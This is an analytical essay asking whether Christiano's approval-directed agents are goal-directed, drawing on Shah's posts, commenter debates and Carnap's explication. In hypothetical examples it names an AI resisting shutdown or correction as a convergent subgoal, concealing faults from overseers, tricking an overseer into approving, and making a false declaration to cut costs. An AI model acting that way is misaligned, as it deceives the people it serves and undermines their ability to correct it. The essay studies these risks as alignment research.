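# Whether approval-directed agents are goal-directed, and what the answer means for defining goal-directedness

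## What is an approval-directed agent, and what was it meant to replace?

An approval-directed agent is a proposed kind of AI system that estimates how highly a person would rate each available action after thinking it over, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want of them), published the idea in an essay on 1 December 2014. The essay survives as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. Christiano (2018) reissued it in a series of posts on iterated amplification, a scheme for improving the abilities of an AI system and its overseer together.

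Christiano meant the design as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which, roughly, has a goal and does whatever would best achieve it. Most people who worried about advanced AI in 2014 had such agents in mind, and asked how to give them goals acceptable to humans. Christiano asked whether designers could build an agent without a goal. Critics have since replied that they can't, because doing what somebody would approve of is itself a goal.

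### How Arthur chooses

Christiano calls the agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh. The overseer is the person (or, in later versions, the system) whose approval guides the agent. Suppose Arthur has a component that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. For each available action *a*, Arthur uses this component to estimate V(*a*), the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think about how good *a* is. Arthur will rarely be sure of this rating, so it calculates the expected rating, E[V(*a*)], by averaging the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

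Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would say, so Hugh doesn't have to be present or rate anything.

Suppose Hugh asks Arthur to book him a flight to a meeting, and there is a one-in-five chance that the host will change the date. Arthur can buy a cheap non-refundable ticket, buy a more expensive one that Hugh can change, or ask Hugh about the date and book tomorrow, when the fare will be slightly higher. Hugh would be annoyed to lose a ticket. He would also be mildly annoyed by the question, since he delegated the booking to avoid thinking about it.

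| Action | Rating if the date holds | Rating if the date moves | Expected rating | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheap ticket | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | £120 |
| Buy the flexible ticket | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.78 | £150 |
| Ask Hugh, book tomorrow | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | £130 |

Arthur buys the flexible ticket. Now give the same job to an agent with a fixed goal, which is to get Hugh to the meeting for as little money as possible. That agent ignores the ratings, reads down the last column and buys the cheap ticket. (The ticket costs £100, and Hugh needs a second one if the date moves.)

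So far the disagreement between the two agents amounts to thirty pounds, but it grows as the list of actions gets longer. Suppose the airline gives a large discount to passengers who declare a death in the family. The cost-minimising agent makes a false declaration, because that is the cheapest way to get Hugh to his meeting and its goal doesn't include honesty. Arthur predicts that Hugh would rate the false declaration close to zero, and so doesn't make it. A designer could add honesty to the goal, but would then have to work out what else the goal leaves out.

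A utility function is the usual way to write down a goal like the second agent's. It assigns a number to each possible outcome or history, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. The agent then searches over actions, working out what each would probably lead to, scoring the results, and choosing the action with the best score. Arthur also searches over actions, but it scores each one by Hugh's predicted rating of that action.

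Arthur also chooses myopically, picking each action for its immediate score and giving no weight to later scores. It won't accept a poor rating today to get better ones next week. The term is a little misleading because Hugh may look far ahead when he rates actions, and any foresight the system has comes from his ratings. Christiano tells Hugh to rate one action above another whenever he expects it to have better consequences, some of which may be years away.

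Researchers still study myopia as a safety property. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a goal myopic if it concerns the state of the world at most one time step ahead. According to the paper, an AI with such a goal often has no incentive to resist shutdown, but it performs worse, and techniques such as process-based supervision (judging a system's steps instead of its results) recover only part of the lost performance.

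### How Hugh should rate

The ratings have to carry information about stakes, and Christiano gives an example in which they fail to. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh's habit is to give 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99, and Arthur drives. The rating scheme has thrown away the difference between a slightly late arrival and a fall into the river. (The same habit would have changed the booking above: the cheap ticket is the best choice in four cases out of five, so it would have scored 0.8 and won.)

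Christiano suggests two fixes and thinks Hugh should probably make both. Hugh can judge the action by what Arthur knew at the time, so that driving over a bridge that might collapse gets a bad rating even if the bridge holds. He can also scale his ratings to the stakes, giving a very low rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and deducting only a little for needless caution. Either way, Hugh does better if he can see what Arthur was thinking, which is hard for an overseer whose agent may be cleverer than he is.

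Arthur could learn about Hugh's ratings in three ways. The sentence-scoring component is the most convenient. At the other extreme, Christiano imagines a component that handles only exact mathematical statements, so somebody would have to define "approval on reflection" as an algorithm. He had tried to write such definitions and was hesitant about them. Arthur could also learn from examples, with Hugh rating some actions and Arthur predicting the ratings of the rest. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high, though in a later note he called it the closest match to the systems he had come to expect, trained more or less end to end on data. Whether this kind of Arthur would begin to influence the ratings it learns from is disputed.

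### The argument that made the label matter

Whether Arthur counts as goal-directed matters because a well-known argument for danger from AI applies to agents with goals. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, named and summarized this "Misspecified Goal argument" in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). In his version, a very intelligent AI system will be able to make long-term plans to achieve its goals, and if those goals are even slightly misspecified, the system will "become adversarial and work against us".

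The step from "slightly wrong" to "adversarial" depends partly on what a goal lets an observer predict. Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One works out the best move from the rules each time, and the other looks its moves up in a giant table. They play identically until somebody reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, while the second now loses to almost anyone. If we describe the first program as trying to win, we can correctly predict how it will play in situations it has never met.

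A powerful AI system may never have encountered a person trying to switch it off. If it has a long-term goal, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, because survival helps with almost any such goal. Shah quotes the slogan "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Aims that are useful in this way, including survival, resources and influence, are called convergent instrumental subgoals. By the same reasoning, the agent has a reason to resist attempts to correct its goal, even if the goal contains an error that its designers could easily have fixed.

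Shah was clarifying this argument more than attacking it. In the discussion under his post, he accepted that it holds if the AI has goals. The argument would therefore not apply to a useful agent without goals of the relevant kind, and Christiano had already described a candidate for such an agent.

A reader of the post replied with a version of the argument that relies less on assumptions about the nature of intelligence. The reader argued that some humans pursue goals, artificial agents could probably pursue them better, and people will be tempted to build such agents for their own ends. The obvious way for everyone else to compete is to build their own. If nobody knows how to specify the goals properly by then, the wrong goals will determine the future. Shah thought this a good argument, but added that it allows for solutions other than learning to align a goal-directed AI. This seems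 right, since the argument depends on what people will choose to build, and a design that was just as useful without the goal would remove much of the temptation. Christiano claimed something similar for approval-directed agents, which he expected in most situations to capture the benefits of goal-directed behaviour while being easier to define and more robust to errors.

### What Christiano claimed for the design

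Christiano argued that an overseer needs less wisdom to rate an agent's actions than to give it a goal. Anyone who gives a powerful agent a goal must be able to say which futures are good, and in the limit that means assessing the entire future of the universe. Christiano thought this was absurdly more than near-term systems would need. He later illustrated the difference with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Judging the outcome requires finding out where the diamond is, whereas rating the choice only requires working out which box is likelier to contain it, given the agent's evidence. A modest overseer can therefore supervise a modest agent. Christiano thought the two could grow together, provided that the early overseers approve of handing over to stronger ones and can recognise a real improvement.

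He also argued that approval-direction avoids lock-in. A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake, because judged by that goal there is no mistake. Designers might also build in a bad decision theory, bad initial assumptions about probabilities, or a bad way of handling infinite quantities, and the agent might be unable to repair any of them. Arthur has few such commitments built in. If Hugh would approve of Arthur changing its reasoning, its decision procedure or even its overseer, Arthur makes the change. When something unforeseen happens, Hugh's judgement of that situation determines what Arthur does.

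The third claim is that the design fails gracefully. Christiano imagines that Hugh is feeling apathetic and would evaluate actions only superficially. Arthur then does sloppy work, which somebody notices and fixes, unless Hugh would for some reason approve of hiding the problem. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, has a motive to conceal the fault from the people who could fix it. But the example may be too favorable to Christiano's claim, because apathy lowers the quality of every rating at once. It doesn't show that the design would fail gracefully if Hugh misjudged only a few strange actions and rated them very highly.

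### The weaker of two abilities

Christiano concedes at the outset that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less able, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to Arthur and would also look good to Hugh. In chess, an approval-directed player makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when better moves are available. In the extreme case, Arthur is so much cleverer than Hugh that it knows exactly what he would say, and it does what Hugh would have told it to do.

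Christiano's explanation of why Hugh would want such an agent depends largely on the ratings being hypothetical. One Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs, and the Hugh whose verdict Arthur predicts can think for far longer than any real decision would allow, with computers, assistants and hindsight. He can also rate very small choices, such as which lines of play Arthur explores, and let those choices determine the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these choices each second, each backed by long reflection, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur can also help improve its own overseer, or oversee a more powerful successor.

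Christiano raised three open concerns about approval-directed agents. The first was whether such an agent would be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer, and he described himself as "cautiously optimistic" about this. The second was whether examples alone could define approval. The third, which he thought was probably the most important, was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without reintroducing goal-directed behaviour somewhere inside it.

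### Act-based agents

Approval-directed agents have close relatives, and in a companion essay on Arbital Christiano grouped three kinds of learning system together as "act-based" agents:

- Approval-directed agents take the action that the user would most approve of.
- Imitation learners take the action that the user would tell them to take.
- Narrow value learners take the action that the user would prefer them to take.

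All of them work from what the user wants done now, and none has a long-term objective of its own. Like Arthur, they have only as much foresight as their user. Christiano had conceded that this was a drawback for Arthur, but he suspected that it was also what made these agents robust. He argued that even a very vague understanding of people is enough to see that killing the user is not something the user would approve of, do, or want done. An agent with a roughly correct picture of its user will ask questions and avoid manipulation, and that picture can then improve.

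The comments under that essay record two objections. Christiano reports the first from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A system that learns to predict humans might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, define "utility" slightly wrongly, and kill its users because that would maximise its mistaken version of utility. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human being, and that the real disagreement was over how hard it is for a machine to notice this. Ryan Carey's objection is harder to answer. Christiano's reassurance works for actions that people ordinarily take, but an agent that searches for the very highest score will also consider unusual actions, for which its prediction of human approval may be badly wrong. Arthur's whole procedure is to take the action with the highest expected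 rating, so Carey's objection applies directly to it.

*Corrigibility*, an essay Christiano published in June 2017, gives the clearest practical contrast with the older picture. (A corrigible agent, in his broad sense, helps its overseers stay informed, stay in control and correct its mistakes.) Steve Omohundro had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Christiano answered that act-based agents are generally an exception, because the overseer has preferences about modification too. When the overseer presses the off button, an act-based agent switches off because the overseer prefers it to, so it needs no special machinery or delicate balance of incentives.

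In *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (iterated distillation and amplification, the scheme in Christiano's 2018 series), Wei Dai notes that "act-based" once suggested an AI that tries to do the same kind of thing a human would do. Most people now use it for an AI that serves someone's short-term preferences on reflection, meaning what that person would want to happen in the near term after thinking about it for a long time. By analogy, a chess program's long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the move that first looks best, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it would choose after a deep search. A preference that is short-term in this sense can still depend on the rest of the game. A person's short-term preferences on reflection can also conflict with what they say they want today, so an agent that serves those preferences may be right to question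 an instruction.

Christiano wrote that these agents clearly differ from the traditional kind, but that "it's not entirely clear what the key difference is". He also used chess to show why. A player can have preferences about a move (castling looks best), its consequences (keep the bishop), the result (win the game), what follows from the result (people will respect the research team), and more distant outcomes, such as living a fulfilling life. In the other direction, a player can have preferences about single steps in the thinking that produces the move. Several things change along this scale, including how much harm an error does and how easily a machine can learn the preference, and Christiano could not say which of these changes mattered.

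## Why was excluding approval-directed agents from the definition called ad hoc?

Christiano couldn't say exactly how his approval-directed agents differ from traditional ones. Rohin Shah had the same difficulty in 2018 when he tried to describe goal-directed agents in general. Readers of his post urged him first toward one position and then toward the opposite one.

In the original text of *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah proposed that an agent is goal-directed if it searches over possible actions and chooses the one with the highest "goodness". He thought this condition was sufficient but didn't think it was necessary, because many humans are goal-directed without having a goal built into the brain that they use to choose actions.

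Shah's post originally called searching for the best action a sufficient condition for being goal-directed. A commenter noticed that this condition covers approval-directed agents, because Arthur searches over actions and takes the one with the highest expected approval, and approval is a kind of goodness. The commenter thought this meant something was wrong with the condition. Shah agreed and edited the sentence, and the post now calls searching for the best action "neither necessary nor sufficient" for being goal-directed.

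Shah also added a note to the post saying that agents that show goal-directed behaviour because they are looking at some other agent are not goal-directed themselves. He linked to a comment giving his reason, which involves an assistant whose user changes goals. The edit left open the possibility that Arthur was goal-directed on some other ground, but the note ruled this out for Arthur and for anything else that takes its direction from somebody else.

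A commenter raised the opposite objection in 2019 or later (the comment suggested a link to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained systems that are themselves optimisers). The commenter thought Shah's original condition was almost right, and would have been very surprised if any eventual definition excluded approval-directed agents. They asked in what sense doing what another agent likes is not a goal, and said that excluding these agents felt like "patching the natural formulation".

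Shah replied that he broadly agreed and would no longer call such an agent "not goal-directed". He still thought it was important to distinguish AI agents that pursue the goals of other agents, such as humans. He took up the suggestion about the link but left his earlier note in place, so the post's answer now differs from the one in the discussion under it.

The two commenters had more in common than this suggests. Three claims were in play, and they can't all be true:

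- Any agent that searches for the action with the most goodness is goal-directed.
- An approval-directed agent searches for the action with the most goodness.
- An approval-directed agent is not goal-directed.

Both commenters accepted the second claim. The first commenter also kept the third and gave up the first, while the later commenter kept the first and gave up the third. Neither the first commenter's position nor Shah's edit came with a reason for keeping the third claim, so the exclusion looks ad hoc, meaning that it was added to the definition only to remove an unwanted case.

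### The objection step by step

The later commenter wrote mostly in questions. As an argument, the objection runs roughly as follows:

1. Doing what someone approves of looks like a goal.
2. It has many close relatives, such as doing what A likes, doing what is good for A and doing what A will reward. A definition that excludes approval needs a ruling on each of them.
3. Calling approval-direction a special kind of goal-directedness costs nothing.
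4. So a good definition will include approval-directed agents, and a clause that removes them is a patch.

Ordinary speech supports the first premise, since people naturally say that someone's goal is to please a parent or an employer. Shah's own test, whether a goal lets us predict what an agent will do in new circumstances, also supports it. Suppose Arthur is playing noughts and crosses on Hugh's behalf when somebody reverses the rules. Hugh would now disapprove of completing a row, so we can predict that Arthur will stop completing rows.

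But these predictions depend heavily on knowing Hugh. We can guess that an agent will resist being switched off if we know only that it has some long-term goal, whereas to guess whether Arthur will resist, we need to know what Hugh thinks about off switches as well as that Arthur does whatever Hugh would approve of. So approval is a goal in the sense that it helps us predict behaviour, but the first premise doesn't show that it is a goal in the sense that made people worry.

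At the time, Shah wanted "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to, but he admitted that he didn't know how to tell the two kinds apart in theory. Without a criterion, he couldn't explain why approval shouldn't count as a goal either.

The second premise is true, and Hugh's flight shows why the rulings could be awkward. Suppose Hugh has a bad chest infection and insists on travelling anyway. An agent that does what Hugh likes books the ticket. One that does what is good for him may refuse. One that does what he will reward also books the ticket, but has some reason to make sure he is in a generous mood when he gives out rewards. Other variants are easy to invent, such as an agent that does what Hugh would have liked before he fell ill.

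However, a single general rule can settle many cases, so a definition doesn't need a separate clause for each one. For example, the rule could depend on whether the agent's aim changes when Hugh changes his mind. That is true of an agent that does what he likes, but not of one that does what is good for him, unless changing his mind also changes what is good for him. A rule based on whether the agent gains anything by influencing Hugh's mood would group the agents differently. So the second premise counts against excluding approval by name, as in the commenter's phrase, any goal "except doing what someone likes". It counts much less against a general rule that happens to exclude approval, though it does show that anyone who proposes such a rule should test it on similar agents.

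The third premise looks the safest to give up. If approval-directed agents are an unusual kind of goal-directed agent, nobody has to deny anything obvious, and everything Christiano claimed for the design could still be true. The only change is that anyone using the Misspecified Goal argument must say which goals lead to trouble, rather than apply it to goals in general. Shah had partly done this already by introducing his subject as a concern about "long-term goal-directed behavior".

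In practice, people drop the qualification. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a page of notes on a machine learning wiki, IssaRice records the suspicion that these agents "turn out to be goal-directed agents after all", because they are still trying to maximise something, namely the overseer's approval. IssaRice immediately adds that this seems to create the same sorts of problems as goal-directed agents do, and gives the example of an agent that tricks its overseer into approving. That danger may well be real, but it doesn't follow from the fact that the agent maximises something. An agent that picks actions beginning with A also maximises something, and it has no reason to trick anybody.

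Classifying approval-directed agents as goal-directed has another small drawback. One post in Shah's own series, published on 7 January 2019, is titled *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019). Approval-directed agents are an obvious candidate for that heading, but they don't fit under it if they are goal-directed.

Calling these agents "not goal-directed" also has disadvantages. In a separate exchange under *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, one reader argued that the assumption that useful agents must be goal-directed had misled a lot of past discussion. Another partly disagreed, writing that because humans are not generally safe, building AI that isn't primarily goal-directed still requires solving many of the same philosophical problems, or the AI will make humans' own safety problems worse. This reader added that such a system may seem to pose less "AI risk" only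 because people can plausibly blame the humans for any bad outcome. The reader saw this as a drawback because it makes it easier for the creators of AI to deny their responsibility to help solve those problems.

So the third premise is false as it stands, but the drawback is modest, and the alternative has drawbacks too. Shah was probably right to concede on the choice of words, but that leaves open whether the distinction he kept is a good one.

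### Why the letter A is a different case

The later commenter accepted one exception to the rule that searching for goodness makes an agent goal-directed. Shah's post had mentioned an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter "A". The commenter agreed that this agent isn't goal-directed, even though it searches and has a measure of goodness.

The commenter thought a patch was acceptable, or even necessary, in this sort of case, because the measure of goodness depends on the agent's representation of its actions, which is distinct from the real actions. In the commenter's second example, a program searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) using a random objective, stops as soon as one of its registers contains 56789ABC, and outputs whichever policy it was considering at that moment. A definition can exclude both agents simply by requiring that goodness not depend on how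 things are represented, which includes the names of policies and parts of the code.

We can make this rule more exact. All of these agents take the action *a* with the highest value of some score *g*(*a*), and they differ in what *g* is:

| Agent | Score *g*(*a*) |
|---|---|
| Cost-minimising agent | minus the expected cost of *a* |
| Arthur | E[V(*a*)], Hugh's expected rating of *a* |
| Letter-A agent | 1 if the name of *a* begins with A, otherwise 0 |

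Now give every action a new name and change nothing else. If the agent takes a different action, its score depended on the representation.

In the booking example, the letter-A agent asks Hugh about the date because "ask" begins with A. If we rename that option "consult Hugh" and another "acquire the cheap ticket", the agent buys the cheap ticket. Arthur buys the flexible ticket under either set of names, because V(*a*) is Hugh's rating on reflection, and a person who understands what an action is won't care what it is called. So the rule doesn't exclude approval-directed agents.

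It might apply to some cruder approval-directed agents. Suppose Arthur learns from quick ratings that Hugh gives to written descriptions of actions. Hugh might rate "apply for the compassionate fare" highly and "falsely declare a death in the family" terribly, although in this case they are the same action. Renaming the action could then change what Arthur does. But this would be a strange reason to say Arthur isn't goal-directed, since Arthur would become less goal-directed the more easily wording misled Hugh. Nobody who wanted to exclude approval-directed agents seems to have had this reason in mind.

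Beliefs pose a harder problem for the commenter's rule. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, where the example of the two boxes and the diamond comes from, Christiano says that an overseer who wants to judge an AI system's action well enough to guide it needs to know everything the system knows, "and nothing more". So if Arthur's evidence shifts from favouring one box to favouring the other, Hugh's ratings of the two choices swap, even though nobody has moved the diamond. Arthur's beliefs are its representation of the boxes, stored in its memory, so on a strict reading of the rule, Hugh's ratings depend on a representation after all.

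But the strict reading would exclude far too much. An ordinary goal-directed agent that wants the diamond also switches boxes when the evidence changes, because any agent that acts under uncertainty has scores that depend on its beliefs. The rule therefore has to let scores depend on what an agent believes, but not merely on how it writes those beliefs down. If we moved the same beliefs into different registers, Hugh's ratings would stay the same, while the program that waits for 56789ABC would probably stop at a different policy. Read this way, the rule is reasonable, and Arthur passes it.

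The commenter then asked whether there was a counterexample unrelated to representation, meaning something that runs a search but isn't goal-directed. Shah's reply didn't offer one, but we can build one from the program in his post that plays noughts and crosses from a lookup table. We give each legal move a score of 1 if the table recommends it in the current position and 0 if it doesn't, and have the program search for the move with the highest score. It now satisfies the original condition. Renaming the squares makes no difference, because the table is about the squares and not their names. But when somebody reverses the rules, the program keeps making its old moves and loses, just as it did before we added the search. Shah had already said that following a particular policy shouldn't count as a goal.

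If there are no restrictions on *g*, every agent can be given a search that makes it goal-directed, whatever its behaviour, so the original condition doesn't distinguish goal-directed agents from others. This is closely related to the claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The commenter's rule about representation excludes only a few odd cases, so the commenter needs at least one more restriction.

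The commenter could plausibly say that consulting a lookup table isn't a real search, but someone would then have to define a real search, and a critic could complain that the definition was written to exclude the lookup table. The "natural formulation" needed amending in any case. Both sides have to restrict what counts as goodness, so it is a weak objection that Shah does so in his note. The better objection is that he hadn't given a good enough reason for his particular restriction.

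### What would make an exclusion principled

Philosophers have thought about when it is legitimate to adjust a concept in this way. Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), used the word "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. He gave four criteria for a good replacement:

- **Similarity:** people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one, although Carnap allowed considerable differences.
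- **Exactness:** the new concept has precise rules of use.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps us to state many general truths, such as scientific laws.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other three criteria permit.

One of Carnap's examples was the word "fish". In an older everyday sense, a fish was an animal that lived in water, so whales were fish. Zoologists found that cold-blooded vertebrates with gills throughout life had many more properties in common than water animals did, and they used those features to define a narrower concept that excluded whales. Adding "except whales" to the old definition would also have excluded them, but dolphins would still have counted as fish.

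This suggests a rough test for an ad hoc exclusion, which is to state the reason for it without mentioning the excluded case and then apply that reason to cases nobody was arguing about. The rule about representation does well because it covers the letter A and the program with the register for the same reason. "Any goal except doing what someone likes" does badly because we learn nothing from it about an agent that does what is good for Hugh.

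Shah's note falls somewhere in between. It doesn't mention approval, and it applies to other agents, such as one that imitates a person who is pursuing a goal. But "looking at some other agent" is imprecise. Suppose a clerk works hard on her manager's favourite project because she has noticed what the manager wants and hopes for a promotion. She shows goal-directed behaviour because she is looking at another agent, so on a literal reading of the note she isn't goal-directed. Shah can't have meant that, so he would need to distinguish an agent that adopts someone's goal from one that serves the goal for its own reasons.

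Carnap's criteria of similarity and simplicity favour the later commenter, because people do talk about pleasing someone as a goal and a definition without an exception is shorter. Neither criterion is decisive, since Carnap accepted large departures from ordinary use and put simplicity last. Exactness also favours the commenter for now, though somebody might still find a more exact version of Shah's exclusion.

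Fruitfulness matters most here. People want to generalise that capable agents with long-term goals will tend to seek power and resources and resist being switched off. If approval-directed agents do the same, then by excluding them we would overlook some of the agents we ought to worry about. If they don't, including them would make the generalisation false, which would give us an independent reason to exclude them, just as zoologists had for excluding whales from the fish.

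For this to work, the generalisation has to be a discovery about goal-directed agents, not part of what the term means. Shah described seeking power as a consequence of goal-directed behaviour, "not its defining characteristic". He also noticed that "we can predict this agent by assuming it has a goal" could mean either that the assumption gives very accurate predictions or that we know too little about the agent to do any better. On the second reading, whether an agent is goal-directed depends partly on what we know, so Arthur might stop being goal-directed when an engineer explained to us how it predicts Hugh's ratings. A concept like that won't support many general truths about what Arthur will do.

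A concept that is useful for one purpose may also be useless for another. The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. In one, a mid-twentieth-century debate, biologists and philosophers asked how to understand the apparent goal-directedness of the living world. In another, researchers on animal minds ask whether non-human animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour. A seedling that grows towards the light is a good example for the first debate but irrelevant to the second, and neither side is misusing the term. Similarly, the later commenter could be right about what "goal" means in everyday life even if a student of AI risk has good reason to use a narrower concept.

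Nobody in the exchange under Shah's post produced a rule that would exclude Arthur for a reason of this kind. But there are three plausible places to look for one:

- **Whose goal it is.** Shah kept this distinction when he gave up the label. He had said something similar when a reader suggested that goal-directed behaviour must have gone into making the lookup table. Shah agreed that some goal or desire picks out the behaviour we want, but added that it "need not be internal to the AI system".
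- **What is ranked.** Arthur gives scores to actions, while the cost-minimising agent gives scores to the results of actions.
- **What behaviour follows.** An agent might count as goal-directed only if it tends to protect itself, gather resources and gain influence.

These lines can divide agents differently. Suppose the agent that does what is good for Hugh rates each available action by how good it would be for him. If the line depends on what the agent ranks, this agent belongs with Arthur. If it depends on whose goal the agent pursues, this agent probably belongs with the cost-minimising agent, because it keeps its aim whatever Hugh wants. If Hugh tries to switch it off, its response depends on whether it thinks he would be better off without it.

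## Does it matter that the goal comes from someone else?

Shah explained his exclusion in a discussion under a later post in the same series. Suppose he is pursuing goal X, and his AI assistant pursues X as a result. If he then switches to goal Y, the assistant does too, because it is aligned with him. Shah felt that the assistant had been directed at "whatever goal Rohin has" all along, and never really at X, which struck him as distinctly less goal-directed.

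He offered this as an intuition, and only for cases where the goal passes from one agent to the other "in a particular way", which he didn't specify. He also doubted that "goal-directed" was the right term. One replacement he suggested was pursuing a goal "not defined in terms of someone else's goal", and another referred to convergent instrumental subgoals.

### Hugh's goal, or whatever Hugh wants

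"The assistant pursues Hugh's goal" is ambiguous. Suppose that on Monday Hugh wants to fly to his meeting, but on Tuesday he decides to join by video instead. An assistant that took on Monday's goal as its own would keep trying to get him onto the plane, and would have a reason not to mention that the airline is offering refunds. An assistant whose goal is to do whatever Hugh wants at the time would ask for the refund.

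Shah's assistant is the kind that asks for the refund, but it also has a stable goal. We can write that goal as a utility function that scores each possible history by the number of days on which the assistant did what Hugh wanted that day. The function is the same on Tuesday as on Monday, and only one of its inputs, what Hugh wants, has changed. Similarly, an ambassador whose job is to live in the capital has to move if the government moves the capital, but her job stays the same.

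Like approval, this goal helps us predict behaviour if we know enough about Hugh. It even gives the assistant some reason to protect itself. If a thief reprogrammed it, Hugh would lose its help, so it has a reason to resist the thief, though not to resist Hugh. Shah claimed only that the assistant wouldn't have *all* the convergent instrumental subgoals of an agent that simply pursued X.

So the example is a good reason to stop describing the assistant's goal as X, but we can still describe it as "whatever Hugh wants".

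The clerk who works on her manager's favourite project in the hope of a promotion also changes her work whenever her manager's wishes change. But if the firm starts promoting people by length of service, she will lose interest in what the manager wants. The assistant has no further purpose, so no such rule would make it lose interest in Hugh. This difference is probably part of what Shah meant by "a particular way".

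### Imitation learners

The example came up because Shah had claimed that imitation learning can produce an agent that isn't goal-directed. A reader doubted this because an imitator of a goal-directed person will sometimes have to predict what that person would do in a situation its training didn't cover. The reader couldn't see how it would do this without performing the same sort of computation as the person, which would make it goal-directed too. An imitator that couldn't handle new situations would seem more like a tool than an agent.

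The reader suggested defending Shah's claim on the grounds that humans aren't entirely goal-directed, so a system that imitates them needn't be either. Shah agreed and thought this argument was enough. But the argument doesn't depend on whose goal it is. It implies that an imitator is about as goal-directed as whoever it imitates, so an imitator of a single-minded fanatic would be single-minded too.

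Another reader asked what would cause the assistant to switch from X to Y. "The agent" could mean the trained neural network, or it could mean a larger system that includes the network and an ongoing training process. If we train a network on a person pursuing X and then stop the training, the network will probably keep pursuing X after the person has moved on to Y. Shah agreed and said he had been imagining something more like the larger system.

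The reader allowed for one exception, which is that the network might have learned how the person decides when to switch. If the person switched because X and Y both served some higher goal, then the network has learned to pursue that goal and is goal-directed.

This makes Shah's line depend on something outside the network. Two identical networks can fall on different sides of it because one engineer left the training running and another turned it off. That sounds odd but may be right, since only the network still in training will respond when its user changes their mind. An agent can also respond without further training. Arthur can read Hugh's message about his daughter, predict that Hugh would now give a low rating to buying a ticket, and change its plans. The example requires only that Hugh's change of mind somehow affects the agent's decisions.

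The same reader then asked whether the larger system would be as goal-directed as a human, since it would show goal-directed behaviour exactly when the human did. Shah thought this might be true of a perfect imitation. But a real imitator would be uncertain about what the person would do, and he predicted that an uncertain agent that gets its goals from a human would be less prone to convergent instrumental subgoals than humans are.

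Shah gave the example of acquiring resources. If the imitator has seen the person acquire a resource, it will acquire it in the same way. When it comes across a new resource, it may take it if it is confident enough that the person would, and otherwise it may look for more evidence. Shah was assuming a kind of imitation learning in which the system can be uncertain and can resolve its uncertainty by watching or asking the person. He said that imitation learning as people then practised it would just extrapolate somehow, so the system might acquire the new resource, leave it alone or burn it to prevent anyone from having it.

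Another commenter pointed out that a human who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own objectives, while an imitator that becomes more capable is only supposed to get better at imitating the original human.

Shah thought that approval-direction was very similar to imitation, and that we could see Arthur as imitating an odd sort of human who deliberates before every action. The reader who had first doubted his claim thought approval-direction was a lot riskier than the narrower kinds of imitation. Like Ryan Carey, this reader worried about searching for the very highest score, but was concerned about flaws in the approval itself as well as in Arthur's estimate of it. Shah replied that any flaws in a person's approval should also show up in the behaviour that an imitator copies. The reader answered that people don't search so hard, and may only consider actions for which their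 approval is reliable. If the reader is right, two agents that both take their direction from Hugh can differ a good deal in how dangerous they are.

### The overseer and the racing car

Shah's distinction is harder to apply when an agent is designed to find out what somebody wants. The usual model of this is an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share the goal of satisfying the human's preferences, but only the human knows what they are. The robot has to learn about them as it goes along. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with Dylan Hadfield-Menell about this work, described the wider aim as designing algorithms that learn and pursue the goals that users, designers and society intend.

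A reader put it to Shah that a robot in an assistance game is simply a goal-seeking system whose goal is "the human gets what they want". In reply, Shah distinguished three kinds of AI system:

- An agent that optimises a known, definite utility function is clearly goal-directed.
- A system that doesn't maximise any simple utility function is not goal-directed.
- An agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it from humans is somewhere in between. A goal drives its actions, but the goal comes from a human.

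Shah put robots in assistance games in the in-between category and said that imitation learners were a similarly unclear case.

The reader then compared two agents. One has the goal that its overseer achieves her goals, so it studies what food she likes and how she responds to different experiences. The other has the goal of making a racing car go as fast as possible, so it studies how the engine responds to different fuels and how the tyres respond to the weather. The two didn't seem fundamentally different to the reader, except that the agent serving the overseer doesn't seem to have problematic instrumental subgoals. Shah said this was basically right.

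The comparison makes it hard to argue that only the racing agent has a goal. The reader didn't say why the two agents should differ in their subgoals, but a likely reason is that they learn different things from their observations. When the engine stalls, the racing agent learns that it chose the wrong means, but it has no reason to question whether speed was the right aim. When the overseer says "stop", her agent learns something about the aim itself.

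Suppose the car has a cut-out that stops the engine just before it would blow up. The racing agent has a good reason to leave the cut-out alone, because the car can't go fast with a ruined engine. But if a marshal waves a red flag because a spectator has wandered onto the track, the racing agent would prefer to ignore it, because the flag has no bearing on how to go faster. An agent that serves the marshal can take the flag as evidence that driving on would be bad by the marshal's standards, even if it doesn't know about the spectator. Both agents will accept being stopped when the stop is evidence about something they care about. The agent that serves a person will accept it in more situations, because a person's objection can be evidence about anything that person cares about.

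### The Off-Switch Game

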